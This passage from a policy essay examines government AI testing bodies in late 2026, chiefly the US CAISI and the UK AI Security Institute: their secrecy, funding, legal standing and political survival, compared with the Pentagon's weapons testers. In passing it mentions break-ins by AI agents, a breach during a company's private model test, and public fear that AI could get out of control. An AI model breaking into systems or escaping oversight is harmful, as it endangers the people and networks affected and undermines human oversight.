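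That favours the critics, though the evidence supports their fear of secrecy better than their fear of deference to industry. Cairncross wanted security to count for more in model testing, and OpenAI was among those defending CAISI, even though such testing would slow it down. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for discretion and secrecy. If Toh is right, officials could take a test result very seriously and never tell the public about it.

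The hopeful reading is also plausible, because the Fable 5 episode showed that a good test has little effect when nobody with power pays attention to it. A CAISI official with an office near Cairncross's might have been heard. But by November the extra money had not arrived, and CAISI still had no permanent director. Both readings could also be right. Staff could gain influence inside the White House while losing their public voice, and that may be the most likely outcome.

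### Britain's quieter history

UK AISI has been through at least as much reorganisation. It carried on after Labour replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in July 2024. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", four months before the US dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that housed UK AISI and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

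Britain's AI Security Institute kept publishing. In July 2026, while CAISI was saying little about American models, the institute released the results of its hacking tests on two leading open-weight models. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that protects computer networks.

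The British institute is therefore about as close to the head of government as CAISI's critics fear CAISI will become. It still publishes, so the danger in Washington probably depends more on what supervisors let the staff release than on where the staff report.

The British institute faced an easier test of survival than CAISI, however. Labour had promised stricter rules on AI than the Conservatives, while CAISI faced a new government elected on a promise to undo its work. The British institute also depends on access that others can withdraw. The White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from it.

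### How much a law would protect

The British institute has lasted without an act of Parliament establishing it. CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing, which several bills would provide. Supporters argue that Congress could then protect it from political interference and that a future administration could not simply close it.

An older American testing office suggests that protection would have limits. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work, and the law requires the office to publish its annual reports. Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes how the office removed years of these reports from its public website anyway. A defence official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile them into a profile of American weaknesses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had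 earlier ordered cuts that took about 74% of the office's staff and nearly 80% of its budget.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | Pentagon weapons testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | None of its own | None of its own | A legal duty to publish annual reports |
| Money | About $15 million in 2026, a third of it borrowed | Almost six times as much | Cut by nearly 80% |
| Staff | Small, with no permanent director | More than three times CAISI's | Cut by about 74% |
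| Public reports | Halted in June, apart from some on Chinese models | Selected results | Removed from public view |

A law can keep an office open, but an administration that dislikes the office can still withhold its funding. Congress would also need to protect the office's money and its right to publish. The legal duty still helped Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross when they wrote to Hegseth about the missing weapons reports. They could point to an obligation he was ignoring, while Budd could only make a request.

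Five Democratic senators called for a "public, durable" framework for deciding who may use advanced models in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), dated 3 August. This went further than writing an office into law. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their view that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework". They argued mainly that customers who fear Washington may suddenly cut off an American model might choose a Chinese one.

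That argument may do more for testing than another warning about danger, because it gives companies and their customers a reason to support clear rules when nothing alarming is happening. OpenAI was already lobbying in June for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. A developer would probably rather deal with technical staff it has known since 2024 than with whichever senior official is interested at the time.

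Companies' goodwill toward government testing has limits, though, since Anthropic and OpenAI have also promoted private evaluators. Speaking to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role government testing would play if companies set up or hired their own testers. CAISI would be harder to replace if other parts of the government relied on it. Its agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, is a start, since NIST says the agreement will support the evaluation of AI systems when the government buys them.

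The June order offers much less security. A new president could quickly revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's order, leaving the voluntary framework with no order behind it. Because the reviews are secret, officials could also let them lapse without anyone outside noticing.

### Whether alarms add up or wear off

People who want stronger testing often expect each alarm to have a lasting effect. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer a version of this, saying that nothing may happen for a while, until "some scary thing happens" and interest in strengthening CAISI suddenly grows. Others fear that people will get used to alarms if they are frequent and usually turn out to be harmless.

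The alarm of 2023 produced an office that was still useful in 2026, and that summer's break-ins by AI agents led to the voluntary practices of October. But after Mythos, Fable 5 and Hugging Face, CAISI's annual allocation remained $10 million.

The polls don't fit either theory well. The share of people who feared that AI could get out of control was roughly the same in October 2026 as in August 2025. It should have risen over such a year if alarms add up, or fallen if people get used to them. However, polls are a poor measure of what people will demand from politicians, and a majority that is already worried may have little room to grow.

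Government behaviour offers only weak evidence of fatigue. Officials acted against Fable 5 within three days of its release, but the Hugging Face breach in July had led to no binding federal rule by late November. These cases differ too much to compare directly, because Commerce could stop people from using Fable 5 with a single letter, while the breach happened during a company's private test and did modest damage. Australia is a counterexample, since its government proposed mandatory evaluation in response to a breach that its own prime minister considered minor, after months of such stories.

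Seven months is too short to rule out fatigue, but another problem is already visible in Washington, which tends to respond to new alarms by creating new bodies. On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers. Three days later, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), news emerged that the administration was considering an independent regulator modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. In October Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. Throughout this period CAISI had experienced testers, but from July it had no permanent director.

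Politicians have good reasons to create a new body rather than expand an existing office. They can announce the new body, staff it with allies and take credit for it, whereas a bigger budget for the existing office mostly helps people they did not appoint. Public support for "doing something" about AI therefore won't automatically benefit the office already working on it.

The new Congress may have the same difficulty. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues reported that, a month later, some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Those chairs will have the power to ask why CAISI's reports stopped, but they may first have to agree on which committee is responsible.
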